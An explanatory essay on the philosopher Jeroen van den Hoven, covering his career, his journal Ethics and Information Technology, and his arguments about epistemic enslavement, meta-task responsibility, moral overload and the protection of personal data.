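# Jeroen van den Hoven on responsibility, privacy and digital ethics

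## Who is Jeroen van den Hoven, and what does his journal publish?

Jeroen van den Hoven (born in Rotterdam in 1957) is a Dutch philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology. He is a professor at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), edits the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, and sits on the group that advises the European Commission on ethics. He took his doctorate in Rotterdam in 1995 with a thesis called *Information Technology and Moral Philosophy*, and reused the title in 2008 for a collection he edited with the philosopher John Weckert. Most of his work since the thesis applies the ordinary methods of moral philosophy to problems that computers have made pressing, such as who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis or what a database may hold about someone.

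### Computer ethics in the 1990s

When he wrote the thesis, computer ethics was a small field whose members still disagreed about what it was for. The best-known definition came from the American philosopher James Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985). Moor argued that people can program a computer to do almost anything, so they keep facing choices for which nobody has yet made rules. He called these gaps "policy vacuums". Filling one is often hard because the concepts are muddled too. Before legislators can decide how to protect a computer program, for example, they have to decide whether it is more like a text, an idea or a process.

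Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist, wanted a narrower field focused on the professional conduct of people who build software. Deborah Johnson, who wrote an early textbook, saw computing's moral problems as new versions of old ones. Walter Maner, who had named the field in the 1970s, thought some of them had no precedent. A standard case was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. So many people were involved in designing, testing and using the machine that it was hard to say who was to blame.

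Moor had also noticed that much of what a computer does is invisible to the people who rely on it. A calculation can be too long for anyone to follow, so even someone who understands the program has to decide how far to trust the result.

Throughout his work, van den Hoven asks what happens to a person's moral standing when computers hold the knowledge. For example, a nurse may set a dose by a figure on a screen that she doesn't have time to check. She gives the drug, and the hospital will ask her to account for it. Van den Hoven calls a position like hers "epistemic enslavement". The patient also has something at stake, because the hospital's records describe him in terms he did not choose, and other people will treat him accordingly. Van den Hoven's arguments for data protection apply to the patient's situation.

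Easier access to knowledge can also add to people's duties. Slump opens an interview with van den Hoven, *Ethics for robotics requires a tailor-made approach* (2017), by asking the reader to imagine a device for monitoring an elderly mother. Her child may come to feel obliged to check on her all the time, even though the device looks like a convenience. Van den Hoven's work on "moral overload" is about duties that pile up until nobody can meet them all. The practical side of his work is called Design for Values. Designers state moral values such as privacy or safety as requirements at the start, then build the technology to meet them.

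### From Rotterdam to Delft and Brussels

In 1997 van den Hoven helped to start Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry, a conference series for philosophers in the field. He spent much of his later career building similar institutions. The fullest recent account of his career is *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, a biography on the website of the World Health Organization, which his Delft centre advises. From 2007 to 2013 he was the founding scientific director of what is now the 4TU.Centre for Ethics and Technology. It began as the 3TU Centre, a joint venture of the technical universities of Delft, Eindhoven and Twente, and changed its name after Wageningen joined. During those years his chair at Delft was in moral philosophy. *Jeroen van den Hoven*, a 2013 profile by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also lists him as vice dean of his faculty. His chair is now in ethics and technology.

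In 2009 he won the World Technology Award for Ethics and a prize from the International Federation for Information Processing, and in 2017 he received a Dutch knighthood. His books include *Designing in Ethics* (2017), edited with Seumas Miller and Thomas Pogge, and *Evil Online* (2018), in which he and Dean Cocking argue that life online can cloud people's moral judgement until they do serious wrong without fully realising it.

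He also founded the Dutch Research Council's programme on responsible innovation, which means dealing with the ethical and social effects of research while it is still under way, and he chaired the programme until 2016. According to TU Delft's *Prof. dr. Jeroen van den Hoven*, a biography from about 2014, he also chaired the European Commission's expert group on the subject, and the Commission relied on that group's document when it made responsible innovation a defining part of Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. This account of his influence comes from his own university, and other people were pressing for the same change.

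His longest-running public role is in the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), an independent body that has advised the European Commission since 1991. He was rapporteur of its 2021 statement on the place of values in governance, according to TU Delft's *New EGE statement on ethics and governance for responsible future making*. The Commission reappointed him in early 2022, when it chose 15 members from 150 candidates. He said in TU Delft's *Jeroen van den Hoven reappointed in European Group on Ethics* (2022) that he expected the new term to bring questions about big data, artificial intelligence and the power of large technology companies.

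Some of van den Hoven's recent policy work has little to do with computers. Barbara Prainsack, the political scientist who chairs the group, lists three opinions that the Commission requested on the green transition in her slides *Towards a Just Transition in Europe*: on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, fairness in climate policy and the value of nature. Van den Hoven contributed to the opinion on nature, which the group published in 2026, according to Delft Design for Values Institute's *New EGE Opinion on Valuing Nature*. He and eleven others also wrote a related article, Prainsack, Patrão Neves and colleagues (2026), *The Green Transition will be just*, which sets out five kinds of justice for judging climate policies.

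### What he holds in 2026

Biographies of van den Hoven list different posts, mostly because organisations copy them from one another and leave them up for years. They differ mainly on which Delft institute he directs. Stanford HAI's *Jeroen van den Hoven* lists him as scientific director of the Delft Design for Values Institute, and the institute itself gave him that title in 2020, when the EGE issued its statement on the Covid-19 pandemic. By April 2024, TU Delft's *Our Team* listed him as scientific director of the Delft Digital Ethics Centre instead. He signed an invitation with that title in March 2025, and WHO still used it in June 2026. He therefore seems to have left the Design for Values post, and the institute's 2026 news item about the EGE describes him only as a TU Delft professor and a member of the group.

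Van den Hoven initiated the Digital Ethics Centre, which brings engineers and ethicists together on questions that come from practice. These include whether transparency means the same thing in the pharmaceutical industry as in recruitment, when an algorithm is fair, and how the Netherlands can avoid another *toeslagenaffaire*, according to India Education Diary's *TU Delft has launched the Digital Ethics Centre*, a reprint of the university's press release. In that scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. On 6 March 2025 the centre became a WHO Collaborating Centre, tasked with advising WHO on the ethics and regulation of AI in healthcare, according to 4TU.Health's *TU Delft becomes WHO Collaborating Centre on AI healthcare governance* (2025). The philosopher Stefan Buijsman is the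 centre's managing director.

Van den Hoven's 2026 article with Prainsack lists his affiliations as his faculty and a unit called Strategic Foresight & Innovation, but not the Digital Ethics Centre. He may be spending some of his time elsewhere in the university, but an affiliation line is weak evidence that he has left his post at the Centre, and nothing else suggests that he has.

He is still on the EGE. Prainsack's slides, which date from 2025 or later, list him among the group's 11 members, down from 15. The Commission appoints members for fixed terms, although several biographies call him a "permanent member". Its president renewed Prainsack's membership for three years in February 2025, according to the University of Vienna's *Barbara Prainsack, Chair of the European Group on Ethics*. If van den Hoven's term matches hers, it runs until early 2028.

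He is also a commissioner on the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government set up. The Royal Institution in London, where he was to give a public lecture, dates his appointment to 2023, and WHO dates it to 2024. The government announced the commission in February 2023, which may explain the earlier date. According to WHO, he also co-directs a laboratory for responsible AI in health, which TU Delft runs with the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the software company SAS.

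### The journal

Van den Hoven has been an editor of *Ethics and Information Technology* for longer than he has held any other post. The first volume came out in 1999, but the editors were presumably at work by 1998, since Lancaster University's staff records list Lucas Introna as a co-editor from that year. Until then, philosophers who wrote about computers had mostly relied on the newsletters of computing societies, conference proceedings and the occasional special issue of a general philosophy journal. The founders wanted a regular place where moral philosophers and people who study information technology would read one another's work, and that is still the purpose stated in the journal's *Aims and scope*. It covers law, public policy, cognitive science, media studies and the history of ideas, and the editors promise to publish good work "regardless of school of thought or philosophical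 tradition".

Van den Hoven is editor-in-chief. Both WHO and TU Delft described him as the current editor in 2026, although the Royal Institution's phrase, "Founding Editor in Chief", might suggest that he has handed over. It is less clear who else is on the team now. In April 2024, Springer's *Editors* page listed Noëmi Manders-Huits and Jonne Maas as managing editors, with Introna, Deborah Johnson and Helen Nissenbaum as co-editors and Herman Tavani in charge of book reviews. Some of the affiliations were years out of date (one still referred to the 3TU Centre), so the page is a better guide to who has been associated with the journal than to who reads submissions now. It includes Moor, Gotterbarn and Johnson, who had disagreed about what computer ethics was, as well as the computer security researcher Dorothy Denning, the epistemologist Alvin Goldman and the sociologist Steve Woolgar.

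Ethics and Information Technology has a large readership for a philosophy journal. According to its home page, it had 636,106 downloads in 2023 and an impact factor of 3.6 for 2022, which means that papers from the previous two years were cited an average of 3.6 times each. Authors typically wait 20 days for a first decision. One 2024 issue, as listed by the Koninklijke Bibliotheek, the Dutch national library, includes papers on whether YouTube should recommend videos for the sake of the climate, technology and pronouns, voting advice websites, and "ghostbots" that imitate the dead.

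### Four papers

The journal's most influential paper on responsibility is probably Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias began from a condition shared by most accounts of responsibility, that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave, and have enough control over it, to have acted otherwise. Somebody meets this condition when the machine is an ordinary one. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine does harm even though the operator followed the manual, and the operator is responsible if they ignored it.

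Matthias argued that machines that learn break this arrangement. A programmer can reread explicit rules to find a mistake, but a neural network's "rules" are spread over numerical weights that nobody can read in the same way. A system that keeps learning in use has to try things out, so some errors are part of how it works, and its behaviour comes to depend on situations its makers never saw. Neither manufacturer nor operator can then predict what it will do, and Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible. Society can give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some harms in the traditional sense.

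One reply is that people often answer for things they cannot predict. A dog's owner pays for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. But this mainly settles who pays. The owner may still have done nothing blameworthy, so the moral half of Matthias's problem remains. Johnson made a stronger objection in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), which appeared in another journal. Engineers and companies decide whether to release a machine they cannot predict, and societies decide what to demand of them when they do. On her view, a gap will open only if people let it. This seems right about future harms, since rules can still assign duties in advance. It helps less with a harm that has already happened under rules that assigned those duties to no one.

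Luciano Floridi's *The ontological interpretation of informational privacy* (2005) concerns the person whom the data describe. Floridi proposed that a person is constituted by her information, so a breach of privacy is an attack on who she is. Her information is "hers" in the way that her body is, not in the way that her car is. He rejected the common view that personal information is property and that a breach of privacy resembles theft or trespass, since someone who copies my data leaves me with everything I had. The obvious worry is that his account is too broad. A shop's record of an umbrella I bought is information about me, but it is hard to believe that a leak of it injures my identity.

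*Detecting your depression with your smartphone?* (2024), a paper by Mirjam Faissner, Eva Kuhn and colleagues in X-MOL's listing, examines how self-tracking apps affect the standing of their users. These apps collect data in the background, compare the pattern with that of people diagnosed with depression, and issue a warning when the two are similar. A warning can help a user make sense of how she feels, but it can also count against her if she or a doctor gives more weight to the app than to her own account. The paper discusses this as a form of epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers.

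In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater objected to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", because the word suggests a system that is trying to perceive the world and sometimes fails. They preferred "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, a bullshitter does not keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They distinguished "soft" bullshit, which is mere indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They held that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, but were more tentative about the hard kind because it requires something like an intention.

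Their argument depends on the fact that developers at the time trained models to produce plausible text, with accuracy as a by-product. Developers have since relied heavily on training that rewards models for answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and code. Whether or not this amounts to a regard for truth, it weakens the claim that models are indifferent to truth in those areas. The claim is stronger where no program can check the answers.

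## What do people owe when they cannot do what they should?

Matthias's responsibility gap arises when nobody can predict what a machine that learns will do. Six years earlier, van den Hoven had raised a similar worry about computer users, even those using ordinary programs. He argued that someone who relies on a computer she cannot check may not be responsible for the harm that follows, but that she has a duty to do something about her working conditions beforehand. In 2012 he and two colleagues applied the same reasoning to society at large, arguing that people who cannot meet all their duties ought to change the world so that they can.

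### Epistemic enslavement

The argument about users comes from a chapter that van den Hoven wrote for a 1998 handbook on public administration. Emma Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, sets it out in detail before attacking it. Her paper appeared in van den Hoven's own journal. The argument starts with a kind of workplace that he calls an epistemic niche, which meets four conditions:

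- Inscrutability: nobody can monitor everything the computers are doing, or keep track of it all.
- Pressure: the user has to decide, has very little time, and cannot call in expertise from outside.
- Error: the system may have bugs, rest on a faulty model of the world, or behave in ways that nobody foresaw when engineers connected it to other systems. Testing cannot rule this out.
- Opacity: the user therefore cannot question the system in the way that people question a human expert to find out whether she is reliable.

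The other condition is epistemic dependence, a term from the philosopher John Hardwig. People are epistemically dependent on an expert when they have good reason to believe what she tells them but cannot check it themselves, as most people depend on physicists about relativity. A user who depends on a system in this way, and who works inside a niche that contains it, is "epistemically enslaved" to it.

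Van den Hoven concludes that it would be wrong to hold an enslaved user morally responsible for a disaster, even one that she caused. He reasons that she lacks intellectual autonomy because she does not know the grounds for the claims she accepts. Without it, she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify her actions to anyone else. Moral autonomy requires both abilities, and moral responsibility requires moral autonomy.

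In one of his examples, a computer wrongly listed a car as stolen, and French police officers who trusted the record shot and killed the driver. Rooksby is willing to grant that the officers were enslaved as far as the record went. She then applies a test from the philosopher Ronald Milo, under which ignorance excuses someone only if he could not reasonably have avoided being ignorant and, given his ignorance, could not have avoided the act. The officers may meet the first condition, but they fail the second if they had less deadly ways to stop the car. The record did not instruct them to shoot, and even if the car had been stolen, they would have faced the same decision about whether to do so.

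Rooksby's objection does not cover every user. She accepts that users of systems that issue orders may have no reasonable alternative to obeying.

### Meta-task responsibility

Van den Hoven did not want to stop at a user whom nobody could blame. He borrowed two ideas from the political philosopher Robert Goodin: a task responsibility, which is a duty to see to it that something gets done, and a negative task responsibility, which is a duty to see to it that no harm comes of doing it. To these he added a duty one level up. Someone with meta-task responsibility for a task has to see to it that:

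1. conditions make it possible to get the task done, and
2. conditions make it possible to get it done without harm.

This duty applies before the user enters the niche. A nurse cannot check a dosing program at the bedside, but the week before she could have asked who tests it and what to do if a figure looks wrong. If she never asked, her dependence on the program is at best a partial excuse. According to the 1998 chapter, quoted in *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022), the effort she puts into checking should be in proportion to the harm she could expect if the output turned out to be wrong.

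Rooksby doubts that individual employees can carry this duty. She separates duties about one's own abilities from duties about everything else. If a man has to feed his dog, the first kind requires him to keep Saturday free and know which bus goes to the butcher. The second may require him to make sure the butcher has meat. In an organisation, the second kind would require each clerk to vouch for the software, her colleagues and her superiors. A clerk cannot find bugs that the designers missed, and if she hires an expert, she cannot assess the expert either. She may be unable to tell whether a false entry came from the program or from a manager who lied. Rooksby concludes that the duty falls first on the group, which should share it out fairly and give staff time, training and safe ways to complain.

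This seems right, but it corrects van den Hoven less than it appears to. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, he assigned meta-task responsibility to IT professionals as well as users. According to Sattlegger and colleagues, the 1998 chapter also required designers to build systems that let users take responsibility.

Sattlegger and colleagues apply the idea to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which supports Rooksby's point about groups. From 2013 to 2019 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. They saw only the total score, not how the model had reached it. The paper calls them epistemically enslaved, although someone checking a file by hand may not be under the kind of time pressure that the 1998 definition requires. Officials told their managers that the procedure was doing harm. The department's legal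 advisers answered that the tax authority was merely carrying out the law, and the concerns went unresolved. The officials had done roughly what one employee can do, but managers and ministers had the power to change the conditions. Sattlegger and colleagues hold that only individuals can be morally responsible, yet they assign duties to whole departments because the records do not let them be more specific.

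### Belief, acceptance and overruling the machine

Rooksby has two more objections, both about enslavement itself. One is that it is everywhere. She depends on her mechanic, on the makers of her power tools and even on her own glasses, and any of them can fail her. Enslavement differs from ordinary dependence on experts only in the pressure condition, and people often have to decide in a hurry. If enslavement removed responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than they assume. I think this counts more against the dramatic name than against the argument, because a driver whose brakes fail the day after a service usually has an excuse.

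The more serious objection is about belief. Van den Hoven held that people cannot simply choose what to believe, and that training teaches users to treat a system's picture of the world as accurate. He concluded that they cannot help believing its output. Rooksby replies with a distinction from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. People believe something when they feel that it is true, and accept it when they decide to use it as a premise. An air traffic controller who sees a plane heading for the runway may believe that the runway is not clear. She may still accept the computer's report that it is clear, because the computer is usually right and she has no time to work out which of them is wrong.

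Something similar happened in 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 passengers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but they did not dispute the cruiser's identification because their captains thought its Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked.

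In *AI and Ethics*, a talk at the European Parliament, van den Hoven (2023) said that people in some settings may now depend on AI so heavily that they cannot overrule it without taking "a moral risk that one cannot justify at that very moment", and are then in effect components of the system.

This wording avoids the claim about compelled belief. The user may doubt the output, or even be sure that it is wrong, but she lacks a reason for overruling it that would satisfy anyone who asked. The idea may also be older than the talk. According to Sattlegger and colleagues, the claim that an operator has no "system independent reasons" for disagreeing comes from the 1998 chapter. Rooksby may therefore have attacked the weaker of two arguments already in the chapter.

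However, the new wording supports a different conclusion. If the user cannot justify overruling the system, then following it is presumably justified, and someone who acts with justification is still responsible for the act. She has a good answer when asked to explain it. Rooksby had already offered users a similar defence, arguing that deferring was rational, not that they had no choice.

The wording also fits fewer cases than it seems to. A controller who can see a plane on the runway has her own reason to hold the next flight, and a minute's delay does little harm. The French officers needed no special justification to hold their fire. The claim is most convincing when the user has no independent evidence and refusing could do as much damage as complying. Better systems make such cases more common, because a refusal is harder to defend when the system has a strong record.

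### Moral overload

The economist Timur Kuran introduced the idea of "moral overload" in 1998. In *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (2012), van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Ibo van de Poel used it to argue for innovation. TU Delft's web lecture *Dilemma of Moral Overload* illustrates the problem with engineers who want to make the world safer and more sustainable, create jobs, protect privacy and still prevent terrorism.

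The simplest case is a moral dilemma as Bernard Williams defined it. I ought to do A, I ought to do B, and I cannot do both. Kuran's version allows for more options and more values. Let X be the set of options that a person can actually take. Each of her values sets a minimum, tᵢ, and vᵢ(x) measures how far an option x realises that value. The options that reach every minimum form her "moral opportunity set":

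Xₘ = {x in X : vᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ for every i}

She is morally overloaded when Xₘ is empty. Whatever she does, she will violate something to which she is committed.

A person who cannot fulfil all her duties can still choose the best option available, but one duty will remain unmet. Van den Hoven and colleagues use the term "moral residue" both for this unmet duty and for the guilt or regret that comes with it. Trade-offs don't remove the residue, because more of one value does not always make up for less of another. For example, no sum of money compensates for the loss of a close friend.

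Kuran listed ways people cope with conflicting values. They make up for a lapse later, find a loophole, or persuade themselves that their values never conflicted, for example by deciding that the train is more comfortable than the car anyway. They also avoid the choice, or keep areas of life with different values apart. Sometimes they revise their values. Van den Hoven and colleagues accept some of these strategies but are wary of people lowering their standards just to escape a dilemma. They add a strategy Kuran left out: enlarging X, the set of feasible options.

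The duty to do so comes from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus. In 1980 she proposed a second-order principle, meaning a duty about one's other duties: people ought to act so that, if they ought to do A and ought to do B, they can do both. With O for "it ought to be that" and M for "it is possible that", the paper writes this as:

O((OA ∧ OB) → M(A ∧ B))

"Possible" here means feasible in practice. A duty to do something logically impossible makes no sense, but people can have a duty that they lack the money or tools to carry out, and technology can make the duty feasible. Suppose new neighbours invite me to a house-warming party and I feel obliged to go, but I also have to look after my baby and there is no babysitter. I could not do both with the technology of ancient Greece, but a baby monitor lets me. If A is impossible without some technology T, the principle gives O(OA → T), which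 means that if we ought to do A, we ought to have T.

Van den Hoven and colleagues conclude that engineers should make sure their products help people do what they ought to do. They call this a meta-task responsibility, which makes the 1998 duty a special case of Marcus's principle.

But the formula is a conditional, so people can satisfy it either by making both acts possible or by avoiding taking on both duties, for example by not making two promises that clash. The argument also supports a particular technology only if nothing else would resolve the conflict. Moving the party to my house would work as well as a baby monitor. The principle therefore supports a duty to look for a way out of the conflict, and a new technology is one possibility.

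### Contact tracing and privacy

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments had a duty to trace the contacts of infected people and a duty to respect their privacy. In *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021) argue that officials too often presented this as a choice between health and privacy when they had other options. The table shows the main options as of July 2020, when the paper was written.

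| Option | What it did for tracing | What it did to privacy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with patients | Identified contacts so that health workers could inform them | Patients told health workers whom they had met | Depended on what patients remembered |
| Pooling phone locations, travel records and camera footage | Let authorities reconstruct possible contacts | Exposed people's movements without their consent | No clear limit on what authorities could collect |
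| App with a central database | Gave authorities data on contacts | Created a store of data open to theft and abuse | Norway, Lithuania and Germany dropped such apps over privacy |
| App with decentralised "exposure notification" | Warned people who had been near an infected user | Kept no central record of names or places | Bluetooth measures distance poorly |

Exposure notification was an innovation that was supposed to enlarge the set of obligations people can meet together. Each phone broadcasts random, temporary codes over Bluetooth and records the codes of phones nearby. If a user tests positive, a server publishes her codes. Every other phone checks its own records for those codes and warns its owner if it finds a match, so no health authority learns who met whom.

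This option is better than either choice in the slogan "health or privacy", but it did not clearly end the overload. Ishmaev and colleagues found little conclusive evidence that any tracing app worked. Nearly 40% of Icelanders used theirs, with negligible effect, although early results from a decentralised app in Switzerland were more encouraging. An app that protects privacy but does not slow infection still falls below the minimum for health. Exposure notification also does less than manual tracing, which it was never meant to replace. Part of the gain came from expecting less of the app, which counts as lowering a threshold in Kuran's scheme.

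### Problems with the argument

It is unclear whether residue can ground a duty, because guilt may motivate me to change things without obliging me to. The unmet duty is a better basis, if it still holds. Van Ackeren and Kühler (2015), in *Ethics on Edge?*, discuss "ought implies can" as a reason why moral claims may lose their validity. If the principle applies to practical possibility, a duty that I cannot carry out lapses, and I am left with only guilt. Van den Hoven and colleagues reply in effect that it applies to logical possibility alone. I think they could also do without residue, because the baby needs looking after whether or not my duty has lapsed, and that need is reason enough to find a way to meet it next time.

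Residue doesn't reliably drive improvement either. *Adverse Moral Selection* (2026), a paper on clinicians, draws on a model by Epstein and Hamric in which repeated compromises leave a residue that builds up and never fully goes away. Clinicians tend to become numb, raise more conscientious objections, or burn out and leave. Objection may force an institution to change, but the other two outcomes leave fewer people who feel that something is wrong.

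Van den Hoven and colleagues admit that new technology also brings new dilemmas. Nuclear power cuts emissions but leaves radioactive waste for later generations, and prenatal tests confront parents with a choice they did not have before. Van den Hoven and colleagues call an innovation moral progress only if it improves matters on every relevant value, which is hard to know in advance. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, add that new options remove excuses people used to have. Before mobile phones, no one could expect people who were out to answer a call, but now they may have to explain why they didn't. Exposure notification created a new problem of control, because Apple and Google could change the system through a software update.

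Sometimes earlier political choices cause the dilemma. Ishmaev and colleagues point out that governments had made hard choices more likely by cutting healthcare budgets before the pandemic. By Marcus's principle, they should have acted when they set those budgets. A government that said it faced tragic choices in 2020 may have been right, but still to blame for facing them. An app cannot fix this political problem, much as higher crop yields cannot end hunger caused by the distribution of food, land and income.

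Another question is whether people should want to be rid of moral struggle. *What Do We Have to Lose?* imagines a "moral Shangri-La" in which advanced technologies help people to act well and the struggle largely disappears. The paper considers and rejects the idea that struggle is valuable because it contributes to moral progress. The question matters for van den Hoven because an innovation that removes residue also removes what was supposed to motivate the next innovation. Much depends on how the technology brings relief. A baby monitor lets a parent meet both duties and leaves the judgement to her. A system that makes the hard choice for her also ends the struggle, but it puts her back in an epistemic niche if she has no time to question it and no way to check it.

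## Why should personal data be protected?

The designers of contact-tracing apps had to protect privacy although nobody agrees on how to define it. The modern debate began in 1890, when Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published the article *The Right to Privacy*, and philosophers have proposed many definitions since. In *Information Technology, Privacy, and the Protection of Personal Data* (2008), van den Hoven leaves the definition aside and asks what moral reasons there are to restrict access to data about people. He compares this to asking why we should protect nuclear reactors, medieval manuscripts, babies and bird sanctuaries, which all need rules about who may come near them, but for different reasons.

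Van den Hoven expects the demand for personal data to last. Governments want to tell citizens about benefits they haven't claimed, and to catch people who use public goods without paying for them. Companies want to tailor their offers and find out who is likely to break a contract. He gives four reasons for restraint: harm, unfair markets, data that ends up in the wrong social setting, and people's freedom to shape who they are.

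### The owner of a blue Ford

To settle what needs protecting, Van den Hoven starts from the philosopher Keith Donnellan's distinction between referential and attributive uses of a description. A speaker uses "the owner of a blue Ford" referentially when she has a particular person in mind, such as the neighbour she is pointing at, and attributively when she means whoever owns the car. Detectives work with attributive descriptions when they open a file on "the murderer" and add details until it fits only one person. A marketing company can do the same with "the owner of a blue Ford" by adding that this person takes the 9.45 train and withdrew 200 euros in Amsterdam on a certain afternoon.

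He illustrates the danger with a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest tells guests at a party that the first confession he ever heard was to a murder. An elegant man then arrives and mentions that he was the first person to confess to this priest. The guests can now infer that he is the murderer, though neither man has said so.

The EU's 1995 data protection directive defined personal data as information relating to "an identified or identifiable natural person". Van den Hoven thought lawyers read this referentially, which would have excluded the priest's first remark and many of the profiles used in marketing and security. He wanted the law to protect "identity-relevant information" instead, meaning any description that can help build up knowledge of a person, even before anyone knows who that person is.

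The directive may have been broader than he allowed. It covered people who could be identified "directly or indirectly", so it might have applied to a file that needs only one more detail to single someone out. His own category is too broad. He points out that "Y is in the restaurant" becomes information about X once we learn that X is there too. By that standard almost any fact is identity-relevant, including the umbrella receipt that caused trouble for Floridi's account. This doesn't defeat the proposal, because nobody has a reason to restrict most such facts. But whether a restriction is justified then depends on the four reasons.

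### The EU definition in 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the phrase "identified or identifiable natural person". Lawyers now argue about whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an agency that deals with failing banks. The board had sent a consultancy comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of their names. According to IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, the court affirmed that pseudonymised data like this can be personal data in some circumstances. That depends largely on whether the organisation holding the data could realistically identify the people.

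In van den Hoven's terms, the board could use the comments referentially, but the consultancy only attributively. The ruling therefore leaves open the gap that worried him, since the GDPR may not apply to an organisation that holds a detailed description of someone it cannot identify.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a test of this kind to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The lawyer Steven Millendorf explains that the draft would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data. Under them, data would not be personal for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. Van den Hoven's argument counts against this, because he thought attributive descriptions could help people find the person described.

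The EU's data protection authorities also opposed the change, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. The member states dropped it. Their October 2026 negotiating position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to agree a text with the European Parliament, where the campaign group noyb counted over 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy in *Ranking* (2026). A definition based on identity-relevant information would cover even more than the present one, which some critics think is already too broad. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

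### Harm

Van den Hoven's first reason is that people can use data to hurt others. When Germany occupied the Netherlands, the Nazis used well-organised but poorly protected population registers to find Jews, take them from their homes and send them to concentration camps. He thinks it would be strange to describe this as a violation of the Jews' privacy rather than as the use of data to harm them. He compares restrictions on data to gun control, which takes some freedom from everyone so that fewer people get shot.

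Seynhaeve (2022) argues in *The ethics of data privacy* that harm is too unreliable a basis for protecting data, because people disagree about what counts as harm and cannot predict it well, especially when technology is changing fast. Harm can also be used to argue both for and against privacy, since privacy protects people from abuse but also helps abusers hide.

Before the war, for example, the officials who kept the Dutch registers could hardly have estimated the chance that an occupier would use them for mass murder. But people often take precautions against disasters whose likelihood they don't know. Seynhaeve's objection is stronger when the possible harm is modest, because then it is hard to say how much protection is justified.

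One answer is that data gives people power, whether or not they use it. In *The Liberal Value of Privacy*, De Bruin (2010) argues that someone is less free if another person is disposed to interfere with her, even if the interference never comes. If a burglar steals a bank's server, a customer may never suffer fraud, but she now knows less about what others might do to her and may buy insurance because of it. De Bruin criticises American courts for relying on the principle "no harm, no foul" in such cases.

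*Privacy and Information Technology*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that van den Hoven co-wrote, describes a similar view based on Philip Pettit's account of freedom. A slave whose master treats him well today still knows that the master could change his mind. On this view, data protection keeps companies and governments from acquiring that sort of power over people. This argument requires fewer predictions than one based on harm, but someone still has to judge which collections of data give their holders too much power.

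### Unfair markets

A customer who buys a coffee also gives the company a valuable record of the purchase. She may not know that she is selling this record or how the company will use it, and she cannot easily check whether it keeps to the terms of the exchange. The company can then use her profile to work out how much more she would pay. Van den Hoven calls this informational inequality.

Van den Hoven doesn't object to people trading their data, but he wants rules that make the trade fair, with terms people can understand and enforce. A fair market would not resolve every concern, though. If an employer offered job applicants a good price for their medical records and explained exactly how it would use them, many people would still think the records were none of its business.

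### Spheres of access

Van den Hoven's third reason explains this reaction. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different goods should be distributed by different rules. Medical care should go to those who need it, political office to those who win elections, and money to those who trade for it. Injustice arises when people use success in one sphere to gain advantages in another, for example when the rich can buy votes or university degrees.

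Van den Hoven applied this to information in the 1990s, including in the chapter *Privacy or Informational Injustice?* (1999). Patients generally accept that doctors use their records for treatment, but they object when an employer or a mortgage lender uses the same records. He calls such a transfer "informational injustice", and he thinks much of what people describe as a violation of privacy is of this kind.

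It can be wrong for someone to have another person's data even when no harm results. Van den Hoven imagines a librarian who knows a reader's cholesterol level and recommends a book on low-fat meals. The advice might help the reader, but he would still object to her having the information.

Helen Nissenbaum, a co-editor of van den Hoven's journal, also started from Walzer. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that each social context has norms about what information is appropriate there and how it may be passed on, and that breaching either kind of norm violates privacy. In a set of slides, Nissenbaum (2013) stressed that privacy is therefore the appropriate flow of information, not secrecy or control by the person concerned.

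Van den Hoven accepts most of this but objects that she does not explain where one context ends and the next begins. People dispute these boundaries, which keep moving, so he finds the idea of separate contexts "practically empty" without such an explanation.

### From boundaries to permissions

His own solution is to break a boundary down into small rules. For example, the designers of a hospital's records system can specify that a janitor may not print patient records and that a nurse may not change lab results. Once they have set rules for each role, action and type of data, those rules together form the boundary, and software can enforce it. The designers no longer have to settle "the privacy issue in health care" as a whole.

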